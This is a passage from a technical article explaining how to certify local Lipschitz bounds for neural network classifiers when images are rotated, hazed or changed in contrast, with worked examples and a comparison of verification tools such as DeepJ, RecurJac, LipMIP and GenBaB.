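# Certifying local Lipschitz bounds for neural networks when an image is rotated or its contrast is changed

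## What a local Lipschitz bound says about a perturbed image

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns a score for each possible class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. Tilting the camera or changing the contrast alters the pixel values and therefore the scores. A local Lipschitz bound is a number L such that, within a stated range of angles or contrast levels, no score changes by more than L times the change in the angle or level. A bound for rotation holds at every angle in the range, whereas running the classifier on a hundred tilted copies of a photograph gives its answers only at those hundred angles.

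### One image, one parameter, one network

For a fixed image, a perturbation function p turns a single number, the perturbation parameter, into an altered version of that image. The parameter is the angle θ for rotation, and a level α for contrast change and for haze, which makes an image look foggy. Setting α = 0 leaves the image unchanged. A normalisation n then rescales the altered image's pixel values to suit the network f, which outputs a list of scores. The composition f∘n∘p applies p first, then n, then f, so its input is θ or α and its output is the scores. The original pixels are constants in this function, so a different image gives a different function and needs its own bound.

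Laurel, Yang and colleagues (2022) analyse compositions of this form in *A Dual Number Abstraction for Static Analysis of Clarke Jacobians*. For MNIST, a collection of 28 by 28 pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits, they normalise each pixel value by subtracting 0.1307 and dividing by 0.3081. They let the rotation angle range up to 0.32 radians (about 18 degrees) in either direction, and the haze and contrast levels from 0 up to 0.63.

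Most work on Lipschitz bounds for networks considers a different region. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022) uses the usual one, which contains all images whose pixels each differ from the original by at most some small ε. Each pixel can change independently, so the region has 784 dimensions for an MNIST digit and 3,072 for a small colour photograph from CIFAR10. The rotated versions of an image form a curve in the same space because rotation has one parameter, and applying haze before the rotation adds a second parameter, which makes the region a surface.

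The curve is a tiny part of pixel space, but it can extend far from the original image. Rotating a digit by ten degrees can turn a white pixel at the edge of a stroke black. A pixel-by-pixel region that contained the rotated digit would then need an ε close to 1, the full range from black to white, and would contain almost every possible image. A Lipschitz bound over that region would be valid for the rotation but useless. Having few parameters also saves computation, because the method of Laurel and colleagues needs one pass through the network for each input variable, which means one pass for an angle instead of 784 for the pixels of a digit.

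In January 2022, Laurel and colleagues presented their tool, DeepJ, as the first to certify local Lipschitz bounds for perturbations that are not differentiable at some points. They wrote that no earlier tool could handle a network composed with rotation or contrast change.

### The Lipschitz constant, local and global

Write g for f∘n∘p. A number L is a Lipschitz constant of g on a range if every two parameter values s and t in that range satisfy

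‖g(s) − g(t)‖ ≤ L · |s − t|.

The smallest L that satisfies this is the local Lipschitz constant on the range. A Lipschitz bound is any number that is provably at least that large. If the inequality holds for all inputs, L is a global Lipschitz constant.

Local and global Lipschitz constants can differ a great deal, even for simple functions. The sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that some networks apply inside their layers, is steepest at 0, where its slope is 1/4. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives 1/4 as the sigmoid's exact global constant. Between 4 and 5 the slope never exceeds 0.018, so a bound for inputs known to stay in that range can be about fourteen times smaller. Some functions have no global constant. For example, the slope of x² is 2x, which grows without limit, but between 0 and 1 the function has a local constant of 2.

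The double bars in the inequality stand for a norm, which gives the size of a list of changes as a single number. Suppose a small rotation changes three scores by 0.3, −0.4 and 0. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change, 0.4. The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary length, 0.5, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, 0.7. The same network therefore has a different Lipschitz constant in each norm, and constants in different norms are not comparable. Laurel and colleagues use ℓ∞ throughout. The constant also depends on the unit of the parameter. For the same function, the constant per radian is about 57 times the constant per degree.

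For a smooth function g, one with a continuous derivative everywhere, the local Lipschitz constant equals the largest norm of the derivative over the range. This is because the change in g between s and t is the average slope between them times the distance, and the average slope cannot exceed the steepest one. With several outputs, the derivative is a Jacobian, a table with one row for each output and one column for each input. Luo and colleagues require the region to be convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A range of angles always meets this condition. With one parameter, the Jacobian is a single column, and its ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute entry. With two parameters, the norm is the largest sum of absolute values along a row.

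Laurel and colleagues illustrate this on a toy network with two input pixels, of values 0.95 and 0.2, and two output scores, for contrast levels α from 0 to 0.1. They calculate that the derivative of the first score lies between −0.01 and 0.19 and that of the second between −0.84 and 0.012. The bound is the largest absolute value, 0.84. If α rises by 0.05, neither score can change by more than 0.042.

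A cruder way is to bound p, n and f separately and multiply the bounds. The product of Lipschitz constants is always a valid bound for the composition. For MNIST, the normalisation contributes a factor of 1/0.3081, or about 3.25. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) calls the result of multiplying layer by layer overly pessimistic. The product is exact only if every step reaches its worst case at the same input, which hardly ever happens in a network with many layers.

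### Kinks and the Clarke Jacobian

Many networks have no derivative at some inputs, usually because they use the ReLU, the function max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Its slope is 0 to the left of 0 and 1 to the right, so at 0 the function is continuous but has no derivative. Such a point is called a kink. Contrast change adds kinks where it clips pixel values at black or white, and rotation adds them where a pixel's source position crosses from one cell of the pixel grid to the next.

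Automatic differentiation software, which computes derivatives with the chain rule, assigns the ReLU some slope between 0 and 1 at x = 0. PyTorch, a widely used library, uses 0. This is often good enough in practice, but it can produce a wrong derivative even for a function that has no kink. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) gives the example 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals x for every x and so has slope 1 everywhere. At x = 0, PyTorch sets both ReLU slopes to 0 and returns a derivative of 2.

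The Clarke Jacobian, named after the mathematician Frank Clarke, replaces the missing derivative with a set. To find it at a point, take any sequence of nearby points that closes in on it and at which the derivative exists, and see whether the derivatives settle on a limit. Collect the limits from all such sequences. Then form their convex hull, which means adding every weighted average of them. For the ReLU at 0 this goes as follows:

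- Along a sequence such as 0.1, 0.01, 0.001, the derivative is always 1, so 1 is a limit.
- Along −0.1, −0.01, −0.001 it is always 0, so 0 is a limit.
- A sequence that keeps jumping from one side to the other gives derivatives that never settle, and adds nothing.
- The convex hull of 0 and 1 is the range [0, 1].

Where the function is smooth, all sequences give the same limit, so the set contains only the ordinary Jacobian. For functions with several inputs and outputs, the members of the set are matrices.

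Jordan and Dimakis proved that the local Lipschitz constant of a function with kinks equals the largest norm of any matrix in its Clarke Jacobians over the region, just as the constant of a smooth function equals the largest norm of its derivative. The result relies on a Lipschitz function having a derivative almost everywhere, so there are always nearby points to take limits from. For the ReLU between −1 and 1, the Clarke Jacobians contain the values from 0 to 1, so the constant is 1. Including weighted averages doesn't change the largest norm, since an average of matrices never has a larger norm than the largest among them.

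### Interval arithmetic

A program can't apply the theorem by checking the slope at every angle, because a range contains infinitely many angles. For ReLU networks with many inputs, Jordan and Dimakis showed that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even an approximation of the steepest slope within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the size of the network. An upper bound is easier to get, and one way is to calculate with whole ranges of values.

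Interval arithmetic does this. Each quantity becomes a range, and each operation returns a range that contains every result the operation could give:

- [1, 2] + [3, 5] = [4, 7].
- [1, 2] − [3, 5] = [−4, −1], where the lower end is the smallest first number minus the largest second one.
- [−1, 2] × [3, 4] = [−4, 8], from the smallest and largest of the four products of endpoints, −3, −4, 6 and 8.

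A computer has to round the lower end down and the upper end up, so that rounding errors cannot leave a possible result outside the range. Kearfott's *Interval Computations* traces the modern form of the method to R. E. Moore's dissertation.

Interval arithmetic gives the exact range for each single operation, but it can give too wide a range when the same variable occurs more than once. This is called the dependency problem. For x between 0 and 1, the expression x − x is always 0, but interval arithmetic computes [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1] because it treats the two occurrences of x as if they could take different values. Kearfott gives a less artificial example, x(x − 1) on [0, 1], for which interval arithmetic returns [−1, 0] although the true range is [−1/4, 0]. Writing the same function as (x − 1/2)² − 1/4, where x occurs once, gives the exact range. The wider interval is still sound because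 it contains every possible value, but it is less informative. There is no similarly convenient rewriting for a neural network, because every neuron depends on the same α or θ.

Interval arithmetic applied to a derivative gives a Lipschitz bound. The derivative of x(x − 1) is 2x − 1, which on [0, 1] gives 2 · [0, 1] − 1 = [−1, 1], so 1 is a Lipschitz bound there. This also works for a ReLU, whose slope is exactly 1 if its input ranges over [1, 2] and lies in [0, 1] if its input ranges over [−1, 2], which includes the kink at 0. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025), a method for regions in pixel space, also uses the input region to narrow each neuron's slope range, and includes a proof that this can tighten the final bound and never loosens it. DeepJ carries a range for each value and a range for its derivative through the whole chain as a pair called a dual interval.

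Repeated variables loosen the interval bound even in the toy network with two pixels. Differentiating the network's formula by hand gives a true local Lipschitz constant of about 0.43 for contrast levels between 0 and 0.1. The interval calculation gave 0.84, nearly twice as much, after only two layers.

### What a certified bound is for

The most direct use of the bound is to guarantee that the predicted class stays the same. Suppose L is a bound in the ℓ∞ norm and the parameter changes by d. Each score then changes by at most L · d, so the gap between the highest score and any other shrinks by at most 2 · L · d. The class therefore cannot change if d is smaller than the margin divided by 2L, where the margin is the gap between the two highest scores before the change. Brau and colleagues give the general theorem for other norms, in which a different factor replaces the 2.

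In the toy network, the unperturbed image scores about 0.90 for the first class and 0.18 for the second, a margin of 0.72. Dividing the margin by 2 × 0.84 gives 0.43, but the guarantee stops at a contrast level of 0.1 because the bound of 0.84 holds only up to there. Beyond that level the slope may be steeper. Within the range, the first class scores higher at every level. Brau and colleagues stress that such a certificate establishes only that a prediction is stable, so a network that is confidently wrong about an image will get a certificate for its wrong answer.

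Laurel and colleagues also propose using the bounds to compare networks before deployment, arguing that a smaller constant is often preferable. But the constant means little without the margin, since multiplying all of a network's scores by ten multiplies its Lipschitz constant by ten and changes none of its answers. In practice the comparison is also between upper bounds, so the network with the smaller bound may be more stable, or the method may just give a tighter bound for it.

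Lipschitz bounds can also be used in training, either by penalising a large bound while the network learns or by building the network from layers whose constants are at most 1. In the second approach, the multiplication rule ensures that the whole network's constant is also at most 1. Brau and colleagues describe this approach as the least computationally demanding way to get a guarantee, since the certificate then takes no more computation than one ordinary run of the network. These guarantees concern changes in pixel values. For rotation and contrast, Laurel and colleagues suggested that a version of DeepJ for graphics processors might help to train robust networks, which they thought the robust training methods of the time could not do.

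## Writing the perturbation as a function and checking that it has a Lipschitz constant

A certificate for f∘n∘p holds only for the exact formula used for p. Two programs that both rotate an image by ten degrees can use different formulas, and one of these may have no Lipschitz constant. The first step is therefore to write p for a single pixel and find how fast the pixel's value changes with the parameter. In the ℓ∞ norm, the Lipschitz constant of p is the largest Lipschitz constant of any single pixel. Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

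### Contrast

Laurel and colleagues change a pixel of value x to

x' = max(0, min(1, (x − 0.5α)/(1 − α))).

Subtracting 0.5 from the fraction gives (x − 0.5)/(1 − α). Changing the contrast therefore multiplies a pixel's distance from mid-grey by 1/(1 − α), and the min and max then clip the result to between 0 (black) and 1 (white). At α = 0.5 the distance doubles, so 0.6 becomes 0.7, and 0.9 becomes 1.3, which is clipped to 1.

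Between the clips, the quotient rule gives the slope with respect to α:

(−0.5(1 − α) + (x − 0.5α))/(1 − α)² = (x − 0.5)/(1 − α)².

A pixel lighter than mid-grey reaches white at α = 2(1 − x), and a darker one reaches black at α = 2x. Its value then stays constant, so the slope jumps to 0 and the function has a kink at the clipping point. In the toy network with two pixels, the light pixel starts at 0.95, and its slope grows from 0.45 at α = 0 to 0.56 at α = 0.1, where the pixel turns white. The dark pixel starts at 0.2 and would turn black only at α = 0.4. Pixels that start black or white never change.

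The steepest slope over all possible pixels follows from the clipping. A pixel that is still between the clips at level α started at most (1 − α)/2 away from mid-grey, because otherwise the stretching would already have pushed it to black or white. Its slope is therefore at most

((1 − α)/2)/(1 − α)² = 1/(2(1 − α)).

This grows with α, so the steepest slope for levels from 0 to a maximum a is 1/(2(1 − a)). Only pixels that turn black or white exactly at a reach this slope.

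| Maximum level a | Steepest slope of any pixel |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.56 |
| 0.63 | 1.35 |
| 0.9 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 50 |

The slope grows without limit as a approaches 1. For a single stored image with 256 grey levels, it stops growing at 127.5 because no pixel lies closer than 1/510 to mid-grey. But the formula still divides by zero at α = 1, and beyond that the fraction changes sign, so a light pixel jumps from white to black. Contrast is therefore only locally Lipschitz, and a bound for it is meaningful only if a is given.

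Balunović, Baader and colleagues define contrast differently in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019). They multiply each pixel value by a factor α and add a brightness β, without clipping; α = 1 and β = 0 leave the image unchanged. This function has no kinks, and its slope in α is the pixel value, which is at most 1, but it can produce values below black or above white. In their experiments they vary α by at most 5%, whereas a level of 0.63 in the clipped formula multiplies distances from mid-grey by 2.7.

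### Haze

Haze replaces each pixel value x with (1 − α)x + α, a weighted average of the pixel and white. The slope with respect to α is 1 − x for every α. The result stays between 0 and 1, so the formula needs no clipping and has no kinks. Its Lipschitz constant in α is at most 1, and equals 1 for any image with a black pixel. Haze changes an MNIST digit fastest in its black background, which contrast change leaves unchanged.

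Laurel and colleagues are inconsistent about haze. Their methods section lists contrast, rotation and the compositions as non-differentiable, but not haze, while their conclusion counts haze among the non-smooth perturbations. The haze formula is differentiable, which supports the methods section. This makes haze a useful comparison case, because any kinks in a network composed with haze alone come from the network.

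### Rotation

A program that rotates an image goes through the pixels of the new image and computes where in the old image each one gets its value. Let (i, j) be a pixel's offset from the centre of the image. At angle θ, its source position is the same point turned back by θ:

u = i cos θ + j sin θ,  v = −i sin θ + j cos θ.

This position usually falls between pixels, so the program has to interpolate. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, write bilinear interpolation as a sum over all pixels of the original image, where p with indices k and l is the value of the pixel at offset (k, l):

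I(u, v) = Σ p_{k,l} · max(0, 1 − |u − k|) · max(0, 1 − |v − l|).

Each max is 0 unless the pixel lies less than one unit away in that direction, so at most four pixels contribute. For a position 0.3 of the way from one column to the next and 0.6 of the way from one row to the next, the four weights are 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 and 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, which add up to 1.

The lines through the pixel centres divide the image into square cells with a pixel at each corner. While the source position stays inside one cell, the same four pixels contribute and the value changes smoothly. When the source position crosses a grid line, two new pixels replace two of the four. The value doesn't jump, because the replaced pixels have a weight of 0 on the line, but the slope can change abruptly.

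In an image whose centre is a pixel, the pixel ten units to the right of the centre has source position (10 cos θ, −10 sin θ), which moves almost vertically for small angles. It reaches the next three rows at about 5.7°, 11.5° and 17.5°, where 10 sin θ equals 1, 2 and 3. If the image near this pixel varies only from row to row, with values of 1, 0.8 and 0.1 in successive rows, the pixel's value falls by 0.2 per row before 5.7° and by 0.7 per row between 5.7° and 11.5°. At 5.7° the value is 0.8 from both sides, but its slope jumps from −1.99 to −6.96 per radian, so the Clarke Jacobian there is the range [−6.96, −1.99].

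In the unrotated image (θ = 0), every source position lies on a grid point, so most pixels near an edge or stroke have a kink there. The pixel in the example can have seven kinks between −18° and 18°, including the one at zero. A whole digit can have thousands of kinks at different angles.

A kink also appears in numbers that Balunović and colleagues give for a different purpose. They follow one pixel of an MNIST digit, at offset (5, 1) on a grid where neighbouring pixels are two units apart. Its value is 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44 at angles of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians. The average slope is −0.25 per radian between 0.2 and 0.4, and −1.3 between 0.4 and 0.5. The source position, calculated from the rotation formula, passes through the grid point (5, −1) at 0.395 radians, just where the fall becomes steeper.

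### The steepest slope under rotation

Differentiating the source position gives a simple result: u changes at the rate v, and v at the rate −u, per radian. Inside a cell, moving one unit sideways or one unit up or down changes the interpolated value by at most D, the largest difference between two neighbouring pixels. The slope of the pixel is therefore at most

(|u| + |v|) · D per radian.

For the pixel in the example, just after 5.7°, this is (9.95 + 1) × 0.7 = 7.7, a little above the actual 6.96. The bound is largest for pixels far from the centre because they travel furthest. In a 28 by 28 image the centre lies between pixels, so a corner pixel has an offset of 13.5 in each direction. Its bound is 27 per radian when D is 1, and no other pixel has a larger one at any angle. A single white pixel in a black corner reaches a slope of 27 at the start of the rotation. Real digits leave the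 corners empty, so their steepest pixels are nearer the centre. For the 32 by 32 images of CIFAR10 the bound is 31.

Since this holds at every angle, rotation by itself has a global Lipschitz constant, and so does haze. Of the three single perturbations that Laurel and colleagues consider, only contrast lacks one, although they write that p is not globally Lipschitz and compute its constant locally for that reason. A local constant for rotation can still be smaller than the global one, because a narrow range of angles moves each pixel through only a few cells.

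The argument bounds the slope only inside the cells, not at the kinks between them. Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024) justify this in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* by proving that their function, the gap between a rotated pixel's value and an approximation built from straight pieces, is Lipschitz. The largest slope where the derivative exists is therefore a valid constant for the whole range. They compute a range of slopes for each cell that the source position can enter, and take the smallest range that contains them all.

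Nothing in the argument depends on the path being a circle. *TSS* (2020), a method that certifies classifiers by averaging their answers over randomly transformed images, includes a lemma that gives a Lipschitz constant for an interpolated pixel along any differentiable path of source positions. It applies the lemma to rotation and scaling, to get from errors computed at sampled parameter values to a bound for all the values in between. With the inverse formulas that Cohen and colleagues list, the same calculation covers the other common geometric changes in a 28 by 28 image:

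- Translation moves the source position to (i − t, j), so the slope is at most D, or 1 per pixel of shift.
- Shearing by m moves it to (i − mj, j), which gives at most 13.5 per unit of m.
- Scaling by λ moves it to (i/λ, j/λ), which gives at most 27/λ². This bound grows without limit as the image shrinks towards a point, so scaling needs a stated lower limit for λ in the same way as contrast needs an upper limit for α.

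### Functions defined by branches

Programs usually implement kinks as branches. A branch uses one formula, f₁, if some quantity f₀ is greater than a threshold c, and another, f₂, otherwise. For example, min(1, z) returns 1 if z > 1 and z otherwise. A program for bilinear interpolation can likewise check which cell the source position is in and use that cell's formula.

Such a function can jump where its branches meet, and then it has no Lipschitz constant. Laurel and colleagues prove a theorem that rules out such jumps, mainly by requiring f₁ and f₂ to be equal wherever f₀ = c. Each must also be piecewise differentiable on its own side, including the boundary. This means that it is continuous and, near any point, always agrees with one of a finite number of differentiable functions. The whole function is then piecewise differentiable too, however deeply the branches are nested.

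The theorem proves that these conditions are sufficient, although its introduction describes them as necessary. They aren't strictly necessary, because what a branch returns doesn't matter if no input ever takes it.

Both perturbations pass the test. In the contrast formula, the fraction equals 1 where the program switches to the constant 1, and 0 where it switches to the constant 0. In bilinear interpolation, two cells that share a grid line give the same value on it, because only the two pixels at the ends of their shared side have nonzero weight there.

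If the branches agree where they meet, the function is continuous, but it has a Lipschitz constant only if its slopes are also bounded. Suppose a program applied haze with a weight of √α instead of α. The image would still change continuously, but the slope of a black pixel's value would be 1/(2√α), which grows without bound as α approaches 0. The function would therefore have no Lipschitz constant on a range of α that starts at 0, although it would have a constant of 5 if the range started at 0.01.

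No program can check agreement for every pair of branches. Laurel and colleagues derive this from Richardson's theorem, according to which no algorithm can decide, for every formula built from operations such as multiplication, sine, exponential and absolute value, whether it is zero everywhere. If f₁ is such a formula, f₂ is 0, and f₀ equals c for all inputs, the branches agree if and only if the formula is zero everywhere, so an algorithm that could always check agreement could also decide Richardson's problem.

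This means that no general tool is guaranteed to catch every mistake, although one can still check a particular function by hand, as above for contrast and rotation. Laurel and colleagues leave this check to the programmer, or to an analysis that catches only some cases. They mention two alternatives from earlier work. One is to use an automated solver to look for disagreements, which is a heuristic. The other is to allow only fixed operations such as max, min and absolute value, which never introduce a jump. They kept general branches because these make the analysis more precise, particularly for bilinear interpolation.

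How a programmer writes the perturbation therefore affects how much there is to check. The formula of Cohen and colleagues contains only sums, products, max and absolute value, so it is continuous however the program uses it. A version with separate code for each cell can be more precise, but a single wrong index can create a jump.

### Perturbations that have no Lipschitz constant

A calculation based on derivatives can miss a jump completely. For example, a function that returns 1 for x > 0 and 0 otherwise has two constant branches, each with a derivative of 0. A tool that combines these derivatives gets 0 and reports that the output never changes. Laurel and colleagues define the derivative of a branch whose two sides have different values where they meet as the set of all possible matrices, which would give no finite bound. But a program can apply that rule only if the jump has been identified.

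Nearest-neighbour interpolation, a common example, gives each source position the value of the closest pixel. In the example with rows of 1, 0.8 and 0.1, the value stays at 1 until 10 sin θ = 0.5, at about 2.9°, then jumps to 0.8, and jumps again to 0.1 at about 8.6°. As two angles on either side of a jump get closer together, the ratio of the change in value to the change in angle grows without bound, so no L is large enough.

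Rotation with nearest-neighbour interpolation can be certified by enumeration instead. The image stays the same between jumps, so a range of angles produces only finitely many different images, and a program can run the classifier on each of them. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, note that earlier work certified geometric changes this way by restricting itself to nearest-neighbour interpolation, and that enumeration becomes infeasible for bilinear interpolation. Bilinear rotation produces a new image at every angle, so a program would have to check infinitely many images.

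Hard thresholds fail in the same way. Suppose a scanner, after the contrast change, turns every pixel above 0.8 white and every other pixel black. A pixel of value 0.7 reaches 0.8 at α = 1/3, where its output jumps from 0 to 1.

Rotation can also sample positions outside the original image, which is easier to overlook. Fischer and colleagues set the missing pixels to 0 and interpolate as usual, so a bright edge fades to black over one pixel. If a program instead returns 0 as soon as the source position leaves the image, the pixel value jumps at that edge. On colour photographs, this jump would leave the function without a Lipschitz constant. The mistake would hardly matter on MNIST, because the borders of its images are black anyway.

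Rounding affects almost every real image. An 8-bit file stores each pixel as one of 256 values, so a rotated image that has gone through such a file changes in steps of 1/255. Its derivative is 0 between the steps and doesn't exist at them. The steps are small, however, and rounding moves a pixel by at most half a step. If the unrounded pixel has a Lipschitz constant L, then the rounded one changes by at most

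L · |s − t| + 1/255

between the parameter values s and t. This isn't a Lipschitz bound, because the extra term remains however close s and t are, but it is still a guarantee. For a classifier, the certificate for the exact formula has to leave room for an additional error of 1/510 in every pixel. Fischer and colleagues handle rounding in this way, by including it in the total error that their classifier must tolerate.

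### Compositions and units

Laurel and colleagues also combine perturbations in pairs: haze followed by rotation, contrast followed by rotation, and contrast followed by haze. A composition of Lipschitz functions is also Lipschitz, so these pairs need no new check. However, changing the order can give different results, so a certificate for one order does not cover the other. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have values 0.9 and 0.5, the contrast level is 0.5, and the rotation samples the point halfway between them. Applying contrast first changes the values to 1 (clipped from 1.3) and 0.5, and interpolation then gives 0.75. Rotating first gives an interpolated value of 0.7, which the contrast change then raises to 0.9.

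Changing the contrast before rotating an image can also make pixel values change faster with the angle, because it can increase the differences between neighbouring pixels. At α = 0.5, neighbouring values of 0.4 and 0.6 become 0.3 and 0.7. This doubles the difference D and therefore the bound on the slope under rotation.

Rotating an image twice gives a different result from rotating it once by the total angle, because each rotation averages neighbouring pixels. For example, turning an image by ten degrees and then back again leaves it blurred. Fischer and colleagues bounded the size of this effect on 1,000 MNIST training images, with a first rotation of up to 30 degrees in either direction and a second by a random angle. Even with blurring and a mask over the corners to reduce the effect, the largest difference they computed was 0.36 in the ℓ2 norm. They conclude that a classifier's robustness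 to further rotation of an already rotated photograph doesn't prove that it gives the same answer for the original. The certificate therefore has to start from the image held fixed in the definition of p.

When a perturbation has two parameters, its Lipschitz bound in the ℓ∞ norm is the sum of the slope bounds for each, so it depends on their units. For contrast up to 0.63 followed by rotation, a pixel of an MNIST image has a slope of at most 1.35 in the contrast level and 27 per radian in the angle. The sum is 28.35, and contrast accounts for less than 5% of it. If the angle is measured in degrees, its slope bound shrinks by a factor of 57.3 to 0.47, the sum becomes 1.82, and contrast accounts for about three quarters of it.

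Laurel and colleagues find that their bounds for haze with rotation and for contrast with rotation are nearly identical, which they explain by the entries for rotation being much larger than the others. Those entries are derivatives per radian, so their size depends on the unit of angle. Multiplying each derivative by the width of its parameter's range removes this dependence. For ranges that are 0.2 wide, the widest in their tests of pairs, this gives at most 5.4 for rotation (over 0.2 radians, or 11.5 degrees) and 0.125 for contrast. Rotation still dominates at the level of pixels, so the unit alone doesn't explain the difference.

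Their rotation plots can be misread because they show the range of angles in degrees, while their function takes its angle in radians. Multiplying a constant per radian by an angle in degrees gives a bound that is 57.3 times too large, which is still true but useless. Multiplying a constant per degree by an angle in radians gives a bound that is 57.3 times too small, so a certificate based on it can be false.

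## Why standard certification tools cannot take such perturbations

Most certification tools cannot bound the local Lipschitz constant of a network composed with rotation, haze or contrast change. Many take a region of pixel values as input, not a range of angles or of haze or contrast levels, and others allow only operations that are too simple to express these perturbations. Rewriting the formula mostly removes the obstacle for contrast, but no similar rewriting does so for rotation.

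### Verifiers for regions of pixel space

A neural network verifier takes a network and a set of images, and tries to prove that the correct class has the highest score on all of them. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, describe the usual case, in which each pixel may differ from an original image x₀ by at most ε. Their method relies on linear relaxation, which encloses each nonlinear step between two linear functions. Substituting these backwards, from the scores to the pixels, gives a lower bound on the margin of the form A·x + c, with one coefficient in A for each pixel. Over the whole set, the smallest value of this bound is

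A·x₀ + c − ε‖A‖₁.

The last term is ε times the sum of the absolute coefficients. This is the worst case, in which every pixel moves by the full ε in whichever direction lowers the margin most. If each of the 784 coefficients for an MNIST digit has size 0.01, an ε of 0.5 lowers the margin by 3.92 points.

Including the rotated images requires a large ε. Rotating an image by only 2.9 degrees can change a pixel ten units from the centre by half the range from white to black, which requires an ε of 0.5. At that size, the region around every image contains the uniformly grey image. The network assigns the grey image only one class, so the property to be certified is false for at least one of any pair of images from different classes, such as a 3 and an 8.

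Fitting the region more closely to the rotated images has limited benefit, because any proof that uses a single set of linear bounds also covers every weighted average of those images, which is their convex hull in pixel space. If the bounds prove a positive margin for two images, they also prove it for every image between them, since a linear function that is positive at two points is positive everywhere between them and, layer by layer, each neuron's input stays within the range for which its bounds hold. Averaging a 3 with the same 3 turned upside down gives something close to a grey 8. A network may correctly recognise the 3 at every angle and correctly read the average as an 8, in which case no single pass of such a verifier can certify it for rotations through a half-turn.

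Splitting the range of angles avoids this, because the convex hull of a few slightly rotated images contains little besides rotated images. DeepG (Balunović et al., 2019) and its successors also replace the ε-region with linear bounds on each pixel in terms of the angle.

Newer verifiers no longer need a region of pixels. GenBaB, by Shi and colleagues, accepts general computation graphs that include sine, multiplication and division, so in principle the rotation formula can become the first part of the graph, with the angle as its only input. GenBaB tightens its bounds by splitting the input ranges of individual neurons. On a network with sine activations, this raised the share of verified instances from 4% to 60%. GenBaB bounds the scores or the margin, which is enough to certify the class over the range of angles, but it doesn't bound how fast the scores change.

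### Lipschitz bounds for the network alone

*RecurJac* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2018) bounds every entry of a network's Jacobian over a ball around an image. For a three-layer network, the Jacobian is W₃Σ₂W₂Σ₁W₁, where the W matrices hold the fixed weights and each diagonal matrix Σ holds the slopes of one layer's activations. Only these slopes are uncertain. RecurJac first computes a range for each neuron's input, which either fixes a ReLU's slope at 0 or 1 or leaves it anywhere in [0, 1]. It then multiplies the matrices, starting from the last layer.

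Multiplying intervals would ignore how the entries depend on each other. Suppose an entry Y of the product so far lies in [2, 3], and the next step multiplies it by a slope s in [0, 1] and a weight of −1. Since Y is positive, the smallest result is −Y, at s = 1. RecurJac therefore sets s to 1 for the lower bound and keeps Y as an expression in the remaining slopes, instead of replacing it with [2, 3]. With s fixed, two weight matrices merge into one, and the procedure repeats on the shorter product. Finally, taking the larger absolute value of each entry's two bounds gives a matrix whose norm is a Lipschitz bound.

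Standard certification tools work only if each layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds constants, and then applies an activation to each neuron separately. The activation's slope must lie between 0 and some finite maximum. The contrast formula divides by 1 − α, and rotation multiplies two interpolation weights that both change with the angle, so neither operation fits into the product of matrices that these tools use.

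Laurel and colleagues give a second limit, that RecurJac is tailored to fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives all outputs of the previous layer. This is a limit of the code more than of the method. Zhang and colleagues point out that a convolution is also a multiplication by fixed weights, and they rewrite max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several values, with ReLUs:

max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b).

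The conversion is slow, however. In *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, RecurJac took 0.22 seconds per image on a fully connected MNIST network and 115 seconds on a converted convolutional one. The paper's own method handles convolutions directly and took 8 seconds on the same network. This removed the limit in 2022, but the method still takes a region of pixel values as input.

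LipMIP, the tool of Jordan and Dimakis, computes the local Lipschitz constant exactly. It takes a ReLU network with one output and a bounded region with flat faces, and it works in the ℓ1 or ℓ∞ norm. The idea is to describe both the network and its derivative with linear inequalities, using a variable a for each ReLU that is 1 if the ReLU is on and 0 if it is off. An optimisation program then searches for the combination of settings with the steepest slope. The derivative calculation has to multiply numbers by these on-off variables. If a number x lies between known limits l and u, four linear inequalities express the product y = x·a exactly:

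l·a ≤ y ≤ u·a,  x − u(1 − a) ≤ y ≤ x − l(1 − a).

Linear inequalities can encode the product y = ax when a is either 0 or 1 and x is bounded. They force y to be 0 when a = 0 and to equal x when a = 1. No finite set of linear inequalities describes the product of two numbers that both vary continuously, so LipMIP fails on rotation when it tries to encode the interpolation weights.

Exact computation is also slow. In the 2022 comparison, LipMIP took 16 seconds on a network with 32 neurons in each hidden layer, but did not finish within 1,000 seconds when each layer had 64. A run that stops early still returns a valid upper bound, but here it was 103, about three times the bound of 33 obtained by multiplying the layers' norms.

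*Probabilistic Lipschitz Analysis of Neural Networks* (Mangal, Sarangmath et al.) presents ProLip, which analyses a program g followed by a network f. The program generates images from a few random numbers z, so ProLip at first seems closer to what is needed for rotation. Given an input box of values for z, it computes an output box containing all the images g can generate from those values, and bounds the Lipschitz constant of f on the output box. It also returns the probability that two random draws of z both fall in the input box.

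Even if g were a rotation, this would be the wrong constant, because it bounds how much the scores change per change in the pixels, not per change in z. The programs are also limited to multiplication by fixed weights, addition of constants, and branches, which covers ReLU and max-pooling but excludes tanh, sine and division. The language's definition does not require branches to give the same value where they meet, so the analysis would return a false Lipschitz bound of 0 for the earlier function that jumps from 0 to 1.

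### Haze and contrast as extra network layers

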